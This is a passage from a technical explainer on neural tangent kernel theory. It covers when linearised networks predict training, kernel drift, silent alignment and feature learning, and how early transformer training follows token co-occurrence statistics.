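| Convolutional, 128 channels | 41.3% | 61.6% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 49.0% | 70.1% | 75.3% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Narrower residual network | 50.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 88.1% |
| Wider residual network | 55.3% | 71.7% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The linearised models fall 36 to 40 percentage points short of the full networks in final accuracy. Adding the second-order term recovers between 41% and 57% of that shortfall, so the simplest kind of kernel change seems to account for much of what a fixed kernel misses. We can't tell from final accuracies when the models separated, but Bai and colleagues also plotted the outputs of the narrower convolutional network over the first 20 passes through the data. The linearised model followed the full network barely past the initial phase, while the higher-order models followed it much further.

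### Data set size and training time

Lee and colleagues found that the final output error grew as they increased the number of training examples from 32 to 4,096, and that greater width reduced it. The linearised solution suggests a reason. If cₖ(0) is the part of the initial residual along the k-th eigenvector of H, fitting that part completely requires the parameters to move a squared distance of

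cₖ(0)²/(nλₖ)

To fit a part of the target whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, the parameters must move ten times as far. A larger data set usually adds many small eigenvalues, because it contains more pairs of similar inputs with different targets. The parameters then have to move further, so the gradients can change more.

The same formula explains why predictions about early training are the most reliable. Fast modes have large eigenvalues, so a network can learn them without its parameters moving far. In the earlier example of two similar inputs with targets of 1 and 0, fitting the difference between the targets accounts for 90% of the total squared distance the parameters move. By ηt = 2 the loss has fallen by 65%, but the parameters have moved less than a third of their final distance.

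The two models start with the same outputs and the same kernel. For a smooth network, the kernel's drift at first grows in proportion to time, so the gap between the models' outputs grows with the square of time, while the outputs themselves change in proportion to time. Early in training, halving the training time should therefore roughly halve the relative error.

The gap between the network and its linearised model need not keep growing as training continues. Shem-Ur and colleagues prove a bound on this gap for training on one random example at a time. The bound does not increase with the number of steps if the linearised model's error decays exponentially. Lee and colleagues prove a similar theorem but assume that every step uses the whole data set.

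Test loss can be a misleading measure of how closely a network follows its linearised version during training. Andreassen and Dyer trained convolutional networks with four hidden layers on 200 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars and averaged the results over 60 runs. The networks had a lower test loss than their linearised versions at step 280, but a higher one by step 10,000. Both gaps shrank as 1/m. The average losses must have been equal at some point between those steps, even though the models were different.

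### Learning rates and the catapult effect

If η exceeds 2/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of H, the linearised network diverges. A real network may recover, because its kernel can change. The m-unit linear network above shows how. With a target of 0, one step of gradient descent changes its output and kernel to

new f = f (1 − ηK + η²f²/m)

new K = K + (ηf²/m)(ηK − 4)

With m = 100, an initial output of 1, an initial kernel of 2 and η = 1.25, ηK starts at 2.5. The linearised network multiplies its output by −1.5 at every step, so it diverges. The real network starts almost the same way, and its output reaches 3.4 by step 4. By then the large outputs are noticeably reducing the kernel, and at step 5 ηK falls below 2. The output then shrinks to 0.17 by step 8, and the kernel settles near 1, half its initial value.

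Researchers call this the catapult effect. In this model it happens when η is roughly between 2/K₀ and 4/K₀. Above that range the kernel grows along with the output and training fails. Other networks have different upper limits. Widening the network does not prevent the effect, because the kernel changes in proportion to f²/m, so the output must grow larger before the kernel falls enough. The usual sign is a training loss that rises for the first few steps and then drops. Uncentred inputs make the effect more likely at moderate learning rates because they add a very large eigenvalue.

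Below the stability limit, the learning rate still affects how quickly the error falls with width. Shem-Ur and colleagues trained 7,000 networks, each paired with a linearised version, on handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers and used the standard parameterisation, squared loss and batches of 128. The researchers tested five rules for reducing the learning rate as the width increased, using 14 widths between 2,048 and 19,484 and 100 random draws for each combination of rule and width. They compared each pair's outputs on 10,000 test images after 250 steps.

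| Learning rate | Value at m = 2,048 | Value at m = 19,484 | Mean squared difference falls as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | m^−1.14 |
| 0.1/m^0.25 | 0.015 | 0.0085 | m^−1.14 |
| 0.1/m^0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.00072 | m^−1.3 |
| 0.1/m^0.75 | 0.00033 | 0.000061 | m^−1.73 |
| 0.1/m | 0.000049 | 0.0000051 | m^−2.72 |

The exponents describe squared differences, so the exponents for the typical difference in outputs are half as large, ranging from about m^−0.57 in the first row to m^−1.36 in the last. The differences shrank faster than the theory predicts. Shem-Ur and colleagues suggest that the networks may still be too narrow for the theoretical rates to apply, or that fitting the same data keeps the two models' outputs close.

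The last row probably overstates how much the smaller learning rate helps. After 250 steps with a learning rate of 0.00005 or less, the outputs may have moved very little, and the comparison does not divide the error by that movement. Using the relative output error defined earlier would separate the effect of better linearisation from that of less training.

### Deep networks

The initial kernel varies more between random draws of the weights in deeper networks. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) summarises earlier work by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok, which found that this variability depends on the ratio of depth to width. When the ratio is large, the kernel varies so much that its average is a poor guide to the kernel of any one network. A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 has a ratio of 0.01, while one with 50 layers of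 width 50 has a ratio of 1. Most practical networks have small ratios.

If the variance of the initial weights is badly chosen, the kernel grows or shrinks exponentially from layer to layer. Guillen and colleagues show that the variance that prevents this in infinitely wide networks also prevents exponential growth in the finite-width corrections. Computing the empirical kernel for several random draws of the initial weights is an easy way to check whether a particular deep network has either problem.

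Even at infinite width, where the kernel is not random, great depth can make it less useful. As ReLU networks become very deep, their kernels become less sensitive to differences between inputs, and the fully trained model loses its ability to tell new inputs apart. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that such a model can still make useful predictions if the depth and the stopping time increase at suitable rates with the size of the data set.

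They also question whether hidden layers really stay fixed in wide networks. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured how far the last hidden layer's activity vector moved. It moved 4.9 on average at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000, although no single unit changed by more than about 0.1 on average. The vector can move this far without much kernel drift, because its initial length normally grows as √m, where m is the width. The increase with width is harder to reconcile with the lazy regime, in which the change in each unit should shrink as 1/√m and the total should stay roughly constant. Here the root-mean-square change per unit rose from about 0.05 to 0.06. Two widths are too few to establish a trend, but the wider network does not seem to have been any closer to the lazy limit.

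### Cross-entropy loss

A network can reduce cross-entropy loss to zero only by making its outputs, called logits, infinite. With two classes, the predicted probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the logit, and this stays below the target of 1 for any finite f. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by making its logits larger in magnitude. Its parameters may never stop moving, whereas with squared loss they stop when the residuals reach zero.

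Suppose again that the m-unit linear network has m = 100 and that its kernel and output start at 2 and 0. When the output reaches 3, the network gives the correct class a probability of 95%, and the relation between kernel and output implies that the kernel has drifted by 4%. When the output reaches 10, the probability is 99.995% and the drift is 41%. The kernel drifts much less early in training because the network can learn to classify the example while its logit is still small. Reaching an output of 10 takes several hundred times as long as reaching 3.

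Lee and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of width 2,048 and its linearised version on 50,000 handwritten digits with cross-entropy loss, and the two stayed close. In other experiments, the two models' logits diverged late in training. They diverged much more if the models had already drifted apart before the logits began to grow steadily, and they diverged later in wider networks.

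Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes keeps wide classifiers close to their linearised versions throughout training. The first adds a penalty of (β/2)|θ − θ₀|² to the loss, which keeps the parameters near their starting point. The second is label smoothing, which replaces targets of 0 and 1 with values such as 0.05 and 0.95, so that the best logit is finite (about 2.9 for a target of 0.95). In both cases the gap between the outputs of the network and those of its linearised version falls at least as fast as 1/√m, apart from a logarithmic factor. With label smoothing and more than two classes, this bound applies to the differences between the logits, which determine the probabilities.

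They tested label smoothing and a penalty on four-layer networks trained to tell odd digits from even ones. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel kept growing during training, as Yu, Tian and Chen had found in 2025. With label smoothing, it settled at a value noticeably different from its initial one. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks.

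Both methods change what the network learns, so the improved prediction applies to a modified training problem. The penalty's effect is easiest to see with squared loss. If the penalty is added to the averaged loss, the linearised network learns only a share λ/(λ + β) of a mode with eigenvalue λ, however long it trains. With β = 0.01, this share is 99% for an eigenvalue of 1 but 9% for an eigenvalue of 0.001. The penalty therefore keeps the kernel stable partly by preventing the network from learning the slow modes, which would move its parameters furthest. To find out only what an ordinary classifier learns first, it may be simpler to leave the loss unchanged and stop the comparison while the logits are still small.

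### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it probably indicates |
|---|---|
| The second-order term for the first planned step is comparable to the first-order change | The linearisation may fail within a few steps |
| The loss rises for the first few steps and then falls | The learning rate exceeds 2/λ₁ and the kernel is shrinking through the catapult effect |
| The empirical kernel predicts training well but the infinite-width kernel does not | The network is too narrow for its initial kernel to match the infinite-width limit |
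| The initial kernel varies greatly between random draws | The network is too narrow, especially for its depth, or has a poorly chosen weight variance |
| The output error passes the tolerance before the loss has fallen much | The kernel is changing during early learning, so even the predicted order may be wrong |
| The output error does not shrink as width increases | The parameterisation allows feature learning at any width, or the learning rate is too large |
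| The network and its linearised version have equal losses but different outputs on individual inputs | The match in loss is a coincidence or the result of averaging |
| The kernel grows but its leading eigenvectors stay the same | The predicted times are too long, but the predicted order may still hold |
| Logits keep growing after the network has classified every training example correctly | Late cross-entropy training is moving the kernel, though earlier predictions may still be accurate |

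## When the kernel changes in the first steps

The initial kernel gives the exact rates of change at the first instant of training, but these are of little use if the kernel changes a lot before the loss falls noticeably. That can happen in a network of any width if its initial weights are small enough, and it also happens at any width under the mean-field scaling described earlier.

### Why width does not always prevent drift

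The two-parameter network f(x) = a·w·x shows the effect of small initial weights. Suppose a = w = 0.01 and the network trains in continuous time on the single input 1 with target 1. The kernel on that input starts at a² + w² = 0.0002. If the kernel stayed at that value, the output would get halfway to the target at about ηt = 3,465. In the real network, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially and the output gets halfway by ηt = 4.6. The kernel doubles by ηt = 0.35, when the loss has fallen by only 0.02%.

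The linear network with m hidden units shows how width and weight size combine. If σ multiplies every initial weight, the kernel on the training input starts at about 2σ². By the relation between kernel and output given earlier, raising the output from 0 to 1 multiplies the kernel by

√(1 + 1/(mσ⁴))

At width 10,000, the kernel grows by 0.005% if σ = 1, by 41% if σ = 0.1, and a hundredfold if σ = 0.01. The same growth can occur at any width, but wider networks require smaller weights. Mean-field scaling has the same effect on the output as setting σ⁴ = 1/m, so the kernel grows by 41% at every width m.

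*Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends this argument to nonlinear networks with L layers, provided that multiplying all the weights by σ multiplies the output by σᴸ, as it does in ReLU networks without biases. Early in training, the relative rate of change of the gradients exceeds that of the loss by a factor of order 1/σᴸ, or about a thousand for three layers and σ = 0.1.

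### Silent alignment

If only the kernel's overall size changes, the network learns the same things in the same order at a different speed. But if its eigenvectors turn, the order can change. Atanasov and colleagues call it silent alignment when the eigenvectors turn towards the target while the loss is still near its starting value, and only the kernel's size changes afterwards.

Their main calculation is for a two-layer linear network f(x) = a·Wx, where a holds the m output weights and W is an m × d matrix. Its kernel is

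K(x, x′) = |a|² x·x′ + (Wx)·(Wx′)

Suppose the data have variance 1 in every direction and the target is sβ·x, where β is a vector of length 1 and s is the size of the target. While the outputs are close to zero, the residuals are almost equal to the targets. With t again standing for the number of steps times the learning rate, the weights then obey

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = saβᵀ

The vectors a and Wβ drive each other's growth at rate s. The response of W to every direction at right angles to β stays at its tiny initial value. The kernel therefore approaches

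K(x, x′) ≈ |a|² [x·x′ + (β·x)(β·x′)]

The new rank-one part makes the network learn along β twice as fast as along any other direction. This part takes a time of order 1/s to dominate, however small the initial weights are. The loss begins to fall later, at about log(s/u₀²)/(2s), where u₀ is the initial length of a. If the initial weights are ten times smaller, the loss begins to fall 2.3/s later but the alignment is not delayed, so with small enough initial weights the alignment happens well before the loss falls.

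After alignment, only the factor |a|² grows. Training with a kernel that changes only in scale is equivalent to training with a fixed kernel at a varying learning rate, so the network ends up close to the kernel regression solution for its final kernel. For linear networks, this match is a weak test, because regression with the kernel from any point in training gives the same function.

Nonlinear networks provide a better one. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. They tracked the kernel's alignment with the targets, measured by the ratio that Lim and colleagues call availability. The alignment levelled off at about t = 50, but the loss and the kernel's size did not begin to change until about t = 300. Regression with the final kernel, but not the initial one, closely matched the network's outputs on test images. A wide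 residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images behaved similarly.

In deeper linear networks, the kernel aligns more strongly with the target, and with L layers it becomes L times as large along β as along other directions. But alignment and fitting are less clearly separated in time. With three or more layers, both take a time proportional to 1/σ^(L−2), so shrinking the weights delays both. Alignment still came first in the simulations.

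Without whitening, sΣβ replaces sβ in the equation for W. Σβ is the input–target covariance b, so the rank-one part of the kernel first grows along b. In the earlier example with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 and true coefficients all equal to 1, b is 43 degrees from the true coefficient vector, and 94% of its squared length lies along the highest-variance direction. The rank-one part has to turn towards the true coefficients later, while the loss is falling, so the alignment is no longer silent.

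Atanasov and colleagues confirmed this by whitening 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. The closer the images were to white, the better the final kernel predicted the trained ReLU network. Even on the least whitened images, it predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did. Silent alignment is therefore cleanest on white data, where the covariance doesn't predict which directions the network learns first. On ordinary data, the covariance and the targets together determine the direction in which the kernel first changes.

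### One gradient step in a deep linear network

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, derive exactly how a single step changes each layer. They study the feature kernel, which compares the hidden activities on two inputs:

Φ_ℓ(x, x′) = h_ℓ(x)·h_ℓ(x′)/m

where h_ℓ(x) is the vector of activities in hidden layer ℓ. This is a different object from the neural tangent kernel, which compares gradients. The feature kernel of the last hidden layer is the contribution that the output weights make to the tangent kernel, up to scaling. Feature kernels of earlier layers enter the tangent kernel only after multiplication by a backpropagated term.

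Under mean-field scaling and at infinite width, every layer's feature kernel starts as x·x′/d. One step of gradient descent on all the examples turns it into

Φ_ℓ(x, x′) = x·x′/d + η² q_ℓ (b·x)(b·x′)/d²

with q_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6. The depth factor q_ℓ is the sum of the first ℓ square numbers, so it is 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers and 385 for the tenth. The new part again points along the input–target covariance, and one step changes deeper layers more. In simulations with ten hidden layers, the measured depth factors matched the formula in wide networks.

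The change has a noticeable effect only if η²q_ℓ is comparable to the input dimension d. When d = 1,000, this requires a learning rate of about 32 in the first layer but only 1.6 in the tenth. Both rates are in mean-field units, which leave out a factor of m.

Bhandarkar and Hanin then asked whether the new features improve predictions. They fitted ridge regression twice, with the feature kernel from before the step and with the one from after it. The step multiplies every prediction by the same factor, which is at least 1 and equals 1 without a ridge penalty. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients, and the new kernel undoes part of that shrinkage. This reduces bias but amplifies noise.

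Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the data. Suppose one input direction has variance 11, the others have variance 1, and there are half as many examples as coordinates. Let ρ be the cosine between the high-variance direction and the true coefficient vector, which has length 1. The step is then certain to help if ρ² divided by the noise variance is between 1.3 and 15.7. For example, a cosine of 0.6 and a noise variance of 0.25 give 1.44, just inside this range.

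For isotropic inputs, which have the same variance in every direction, no combination of step size and penalty beats the original kernel with its best penalty. The same is true if the strong direction is at right angles to the true coefficients.

Nonlinear networks are less restricted. Bhandarkar and Hanin point to earlier work in which one step improved a two-layer nonlinear network on isotropic inputs. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, describe how the feature kernel changes in such a network. Their targets are nonlinear functions of the input's component along one direction, and must include a linear part. After one large step, the feature kernel is approximately the initial kernel applied to inputs stretched along the target's direction. The network then treats the data as if they had more variance in that direction. For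 ReLU networks, the step mixes some of the leading modes as well as changing their eigenvalues.

### How fast the kernel changes in ordinary training

These calculations rely on linear networks, artificial data or a single step. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured the tangent kernel of image classifiers under ordinary conditions. In their main experiments, they trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, for 200 passes through the data. They defined the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so growth in overall size does not affect it.

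The kernel changed fastest at the start, slowed within two or three passes, and then kept changing at a low, steady speed. This steady speed also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so lowering the learning rate did not cause it.

The same few passes largely determined which low-error region the network would end in. The researchers copied a partly trained network and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made during the first two or three passes ended at solutions separated by a region of high error, while copies made later ended in the same low-error region.

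To find out when the kernel becomes useful, Fort and colleagues trained the full network for a while, linearised it, and then trained only the linearised version. Linearising after three or four passes through the training data cut the error to a third or less of the initial kernel's error. Linearising after 30 to 90 passes was enough to match the full network trained for all 200. The comparison slightly favours the linearised model, because the researchers used the test error to choose when to stop training it.

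Large learning rates explain only part of the initial kernel's poor performance. Nonlinear training that switched to a very low learning rate still did better than training that switched to the linearised model, but only if the switch came in the first few passes through the data.

These measurements cannot show how much the kernel changes in the first ten or hundred steps, because each kernel speed compares the kernel at two points 0.4 passes apart, and the network sees 20,000 images between them. The covariance equation might correctly predict the first thing such a network learns even though the kernel looks quite different by the end of the first pass.

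### Restarting the linearisation later

If the kernel changes rapidly and then settles, the linearised solution can start at a later time t₀. It then uses the residuals at t₀ and replaces H with H₁, the same matrix computed from the kernel at t₀. The eigenvectors of H₁ give the order and timing of whatever the network has not yet learned. This approach requires training the network up to t₀ and does not describe training before then. It also needs the same checks as a linearisation at initialisation, since the kernel may keep drifting.

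*Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties* (Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway, 2025) applies this approach in particle physics. Parton distribution functions describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum, and one research collaboration fits them to collider data with small neural networks. Chiefa and colleagues trained 100 such networks with plain gradient descent to fit one combination of these functions to simulated data. The networks have hidden layers of only 25 and 20 units, so their kernels are unlikely to stay fixed during training.

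Early in training, the kernel changed by up to 6% from one measurement to the next, but it became nearly constant after about 20,000 passes. The leading eigenvalues kept their order, but the third, fourth and fifth grew by a factor of 10 to 100. Learning times predicted from the initial kernel would therefore have been far too long for the corresponding functions. Adding noise to the data made little difference to these results.

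Once the kernel had settled, a closed formula gave the network's output at any later time as one matrix times the starting outputs plus another matrix times the data. The formula separates the influence of the random starting function from that of the data, and lets physicists calculate how uncertainty in the data propagates to the fitted function.

### What survives of the predicted order

In the particle-physics fits, the eigenvalues kept their order, but the timing of learning changed. The three-layer ReLU networks that Karkada and colleagues trained on single Hermite polynomials, each with variance 1, also kept the predicted order when they learned features.

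In the feature-learning regime, the time to reach a mean squared error of 0.1 was proportional to 1/√λ instead of 1/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue that the Hermite formula predicts for a fixed kernel. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore took about ten times as long to learn, rather than a hundred times. This held for Gaussian data and for CIFAR-5m images. On Gaussian data, it also held when the researchers varied the depth, width, learning rate, batch size and covariance. With even stronger feature learning, the exponent fell from 0.5 to about 0.4, though the researchers suspect that this value depends on the details of the set-up.

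A two-layer linear network shows where the square root could come from. Suppose the data have variance γ along a principal direction u, and the target is u·x/√γ, which has variance 1. The true coefficient is 1/√γ, and the input–target covariance has length √γ. Let p = a·Wu be the network's current coefficient. If the weights start small, a and Wu soon become almost equal, so each has squared length p and the kernel along u is 2p times the dot product. The covariance equation still holds with this growing kernel in place of the constant k:

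dp/dt = 2p(√γ − γp)

The fraction of the target that the network has fitted is q = √γ p, and it obeys

dq/dt = 2√γ q(1 − q)

This is logistic growth at rate 2√γ. Starting from a small fraction q₀, the network has fitted half the target at

t = log(1/q₀ − 1)/(2√γ)

The initial kernel's eigenvalue for this function is 2p₀γ, where p₀ is the initial value of p. Apart from the logarithm, the time is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue. For most of this time, the weights are growing from their small initial values at a rate set by b, not by the variance. The table compares three such targets for a fixed kernel with k = 1 and for a growing kernel with p₀ = 0.0001.

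| Variance | Length of b | Half-time, fixed kernel | Half-time, growing kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.17 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 9.9 |

The times are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 16 with the fixed kernel and roughly 1 to 2 to 4 with the growing kernel. The second ratio is approximate because of the logarithm.

The derivation covers only linear functions, whereas the measured law also held for higher-degree polynomials. The derivation also assumes that every target has variance 1. If all the true coefficients are 1 instead, b equals the variance, and the times return to a ratio of roughly 1 to 4 to 16. If the target has a small enough coefficient along the strongest direction, the order reverses, as in the earlier example where a two-layer network learned its lower-variance coordinate first. The experiments of Karkada and colleagues are therefore good evidence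 about separate targets of equal size, but weaker evidence about the order in which a network learns the parts of one target, because those parts usually differ in size.

An exact solution by Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, connects the two regimes. They study a wide two-layer linear network in which each principal direction of the inputs drives its own part of the output. Write c for the size of the true coefficient along a direction of variance γ. The network learns this coefficient at a rate proportional to

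γ√(S² + 4g²c²)

where S is the sum of the initial weight variances in the two layers and g controls the strength of feature learning. If S is much larger than gc, the rate is proportional to the variance and the size of the target has no effect, as with a fixed kernel. If gc is much larger than S, the rate is proportional to γc, the input–target covariance. Setting c = 1/√γ then gives the square root.

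Nakamuta and Teramae assume that the true coefficients shrink along with the variances. Under this assumption, the principal directions of the hidden layer keep their rank order throughout training.

### The objection that a fixed kernel cannot learn features

A common objection to kernel theories is that they leave out feature learning, which makes deep networks useful. In the infinite-width limit of the 2018 theorem, each hidden unit's response to an input stays at its random initial value. Hidden units therefore never learn to detect edges, faces or parts of speech, and the network gains no new features to reuse on another task.

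Considerable evidence supports this objection. Lobo and colleagues discuss isotropic inputs whose target depends on only one direction. Learning such a target typically takes a number of examples proportional to the input dimension d, but a fixed kernel would need unlimited data to learn it to arbitrary precision, because the number of examples it needs grows with degree, as described earlier. In 1,000 dimensions, a cubic part alone takes a fixed kernel about a billion examples. A network that has found the relevant direction only has to learn a function of one variable. The threefold fall in error that Fort and colleagues measured on photographs after a few passes also suggests that learned features matter a great deal.

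One reply is that a fixed kernel does have features, namely the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. A large network has so many of these that weighting them differently can produce very complicated functions. If so, a fixed kernel is not limited to simple functions, but it may still need too much data.

A stronger reply is to show that a fixed kernel can do something that seemed to require feature learning. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) does this for in-context learning, the ability to infer a task from examples in the input. In one experiment, each input contains seven example pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, plus a new point whose output the model has to predict. The training data use only 16 rules, and the test is whether the model can apply a rule it has never seen.

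With more training inputs, kernel regression with a fixed kernel first learned the average of the 16 rules. It then learned approximately a third-degree polynomial of the input, which also worked on new rules. In theory, it eventually memorises the 16 rules and gets worse on new ones. The experiments used up to 50,000 training inputs, and Turnbull and Simon calculated the curves beyond that from the kernel's eigenvalues.

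One can roughly estimate the output for a new point x by adding up yᵢ(xᵢ·x) over the examples in the input. Each term multiplies three parts of the input, so a third-degree polynomial is enough for this estimate. Up to a constant factor, the sum is b·x, the first change that the covariance equation predicts for a model trained on those examples.

Turnbull and Simon also report that removing higher-order statistics from the set of training rules delayed memorisation in transformers, as the kernel theory predicts. They agree that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. Their result refutes the claim that in-context learning requires feature learning, but does not affect the argument about the amount of data.

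The initial kernel is least reliable for predicting what a network learns first when the kernel changes direction before the loss falls. A simple test is to compute the cosine between the current and initial kernel matrices when the loss has fallen by, say, 10%. If the cosine is still close to 1, the order predicted by the initial kernel is probably reliable for that part of training, although the network may learn faster than predicted if the kernel has grown. If the cosine is much lower, the input–target covariance is likely to predict the order better than the initial eigenvalues.

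## Applying the prediction to language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. In the simplest such model, the data covariance reduces to counts of tokens, and the input–target covariance to counts of neighbouring pairs. These counts also predict the first changes in a transformer, the architecture of today's large language models, but most of what a transformer learns beyond these pair counts comes from kernel drift.

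### From input coordinates to tokens

Consider a model that predicts the next token from the current one alone. With a vocabulary of d tokens, the input x is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the current token's coordinate and 0 in the others. The model multiplies x by a d × d weight matrix to get one logit for each possible next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

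One-hot inputs have a nonzero mean, so the matrix in the covariance equation is Σ + μμᵀ, the average of xxᵀ. No two coordinates are ever 1 at once, so this matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the token frequencies P(i). Each token's one-hot vector is an eigenvector, with the token's frequency as its eigenvalue. With squared loss, the model learns what follows a token a thousand times faster if the token makes up 5% of the text than if it makes up 0.005%. Different one-hot vectors are also orthogonal, so a training step on "car" never changes the prediction after "truck", however similarly people use the two words.

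With cross-entropy loss, the residual is the one-hot target minus the vector of predicted probabilities. If the weights start at zero, every token has probability 1/d, and the first change in the weights is proportional to

Bᵢⱼ = P(i) [P(j | i) − 1/d]

where P(j | i) is the probability that token j comes straight after token i. This centred table of token pairs, or bigrams, takes the place of the input–target covariance b. Frequent tokens again move first, because P(i) multiplies the whole row. In a vocabulary of 3,000 words, if "red" makes up 1% of the text and "truck" follows it 10% of the time, the entry for the pair is about 0.001. For a word a hundred times rarer than "red", with the same chance of "truck" coming next, the entry is 0.00001.

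### The order in which a transformer's weights grow

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to a transformer that has attention layers but no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the fully connected blocks in ordinary transformers. Each position in the text has a vector with one coordinate per vocabulary token. At each position, an attention layer takes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, multiplies it by a value matrix, and adds the result to the vector already there. An attention matrix and some numbers for relative position determine the weights in the average. After the last layer, an output matrix turns each vector into logits.

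Suppose every weight starts at zero. The tokens still reach the output matrix, because each layer adds to the existing vectors instead of replacing them, so the output weights move at the first step. The gradient for the value weights contains the output weights as a factor, so it is zero until the second step. The gradient for the attention weights contains both the output and the value weights, so they first move at the third. After t steps, the largest terms are:

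| Weights | Leading term | Coefficient after 5 steps with η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | ηt B | 0.025 |
| Value | η² t(t − 1)/2 × CᵀBᵀ | 0.00025 |
| Attention | η⁴ t(t − 1)(t − 2)(3t − 1)/24 × Q | 0.00000002 |

C is a centred table of how often each token appears anywhere before another in the text. In children's stories, for example, "pond", "lake" and "boat" often come before "fish". Q measures how useful one token is for predicting what comes after another, given B and C. The leading terms are the same in every layer, so the layers begin by learning the same things.

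The initial kernel captures only the first row of the table. When all the weights are zero, the output has no gradient with respect to the value or attention weights. The kernel for any one logit is then 1 if two passages end in the same token and 0 otherwise. The linearised network can therefore learn which token follows which, but it cannot use the rest of the passage, so everything else in the table must come from changes in the kernel.

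The effects on the logits are even more spread out in time than the growth of the weights. Multiplying the terms together shows that the bigram part of the logits grows as ηt, the part that uses an unweighted average of the earlier tokens as (ηt)³, and the effect of learned attention as (ηt)⁷. The averaging part is the first to share information between words. It depends on the matrix CᵀBᵀB, and BᵀB has large entries for pairs of tokens that tend to follow the same tokens, such as "happy" and "sad". An earlier "pond" therefore raises the logit for "fish" and, to some extent, for words that occur in similar places.

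### A five-step theorem and a 3,200-step experiment

Im and colleagues proved bounds on the error of these leading terms for full-batch gradient descent. With L layers and sequences of T tokens, the bounds hold while

ηt ≤ the smaller of 5/(8√T) and 1/(12L)

They tested the prediction by training a three-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 3,000 words and sequences of 200 words. With these settings, the two limits are 0.044 and 0.028, so the theorem covers five steps at a learning rate of 0.005. The training set had 65,536 sequences in batches of 2,048, so each pass took 32 steps and the 100 passes they measured took 3,200.

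Even for those five steps, the guarantee is weak. After step five, the theorem allows an error of about 0.000025 in the attention weights, over a thousand times the coefficient in the table, so it does not establish that these weights point in the predicted direction. With these settings, the version of the theorem for random starting weights applies only if their standard deviation is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

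The measured agreement was much closer than the theorem guarantees. Over all 100 passes, the cosine between the learned weights and their leading terms stayed at or above 0.998 for the output, value and attention weights. The theorem covers no steps at a learning rate ten times larger, but at that rate every cosine was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The starting value is the natural logarithm of 3,000, the loss of a model that gives every word the same probability.

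The agreement probably lasts because the residuals hardly change while the predicted probabilities are close to uniform, so every step pushes the output weights in nearly the same direction. This also makes the result at the smaller learning rate less surprising, because ηt reaches only 16 over 3,200 steps, and the logit for "truck" after "red" in the earlier example would reach about 0.016. The larger learning rate gets as far in ten passes, so its later passes are a better test. Even so, a loss of 5.35 is equivalent to choosing among about 210 equally likely words, so the model is still early in learning to write simple stories.

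A cosine also doesn't measure size. If the attention weights grew as the second power of ηt instead of the fourth, their cosine with the leading term could be just as high. Another experiment gives some evidence about size. Im and colleagues took the model trained at the larger rate and removed the leading term from one weight matrix at a time. Removing it from an attention matrix raised the loss from 5.349 to at most 5.361. Removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, and removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than before training. This fits the predicted order of sizes, although the output matrix would matter most in any case because every prediction passes through it.

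### Early training in Pythia

Ordinary language models have MLPs, several attention heads per layer and vectors much shorter than the vocabulary, so researchers cannot compare their weights with B, C and Q directly. Im and colleagues instead fed each token on its own into Pythia-1.4B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, and recorded the vector each layer produced. They used these vectors to calculate the similarity between every pair of tokens, then compared the results with the similarities implied by the leading term for the value weights. They did much the same for the attention weights. They calculated the theoretical tables from 100,000 samples of web text.

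Early in training, the token vectors agreed very strongly with the theory in all layers, and the attention weights did so in all layers except the first. The agreement then declined gradually, starting in the earlier layers. A second collection of web text gave very similar results for the token vectors.

This is good evidence that Pythia's early representations reflect simple statistics about which tokens occur together, but much weaker evidence for the mechanism in the theorem. Other training processes could produce similar representations from the same statistics, and feeding in single tokens does not test how the model uses context. The comparison also does not show that the output weights moved first. Pythia starts from ordinary random weights, so all its layers receive gradients from the first step, and it was trained with Adam, which largely cancels differences in gradient size between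 layers.

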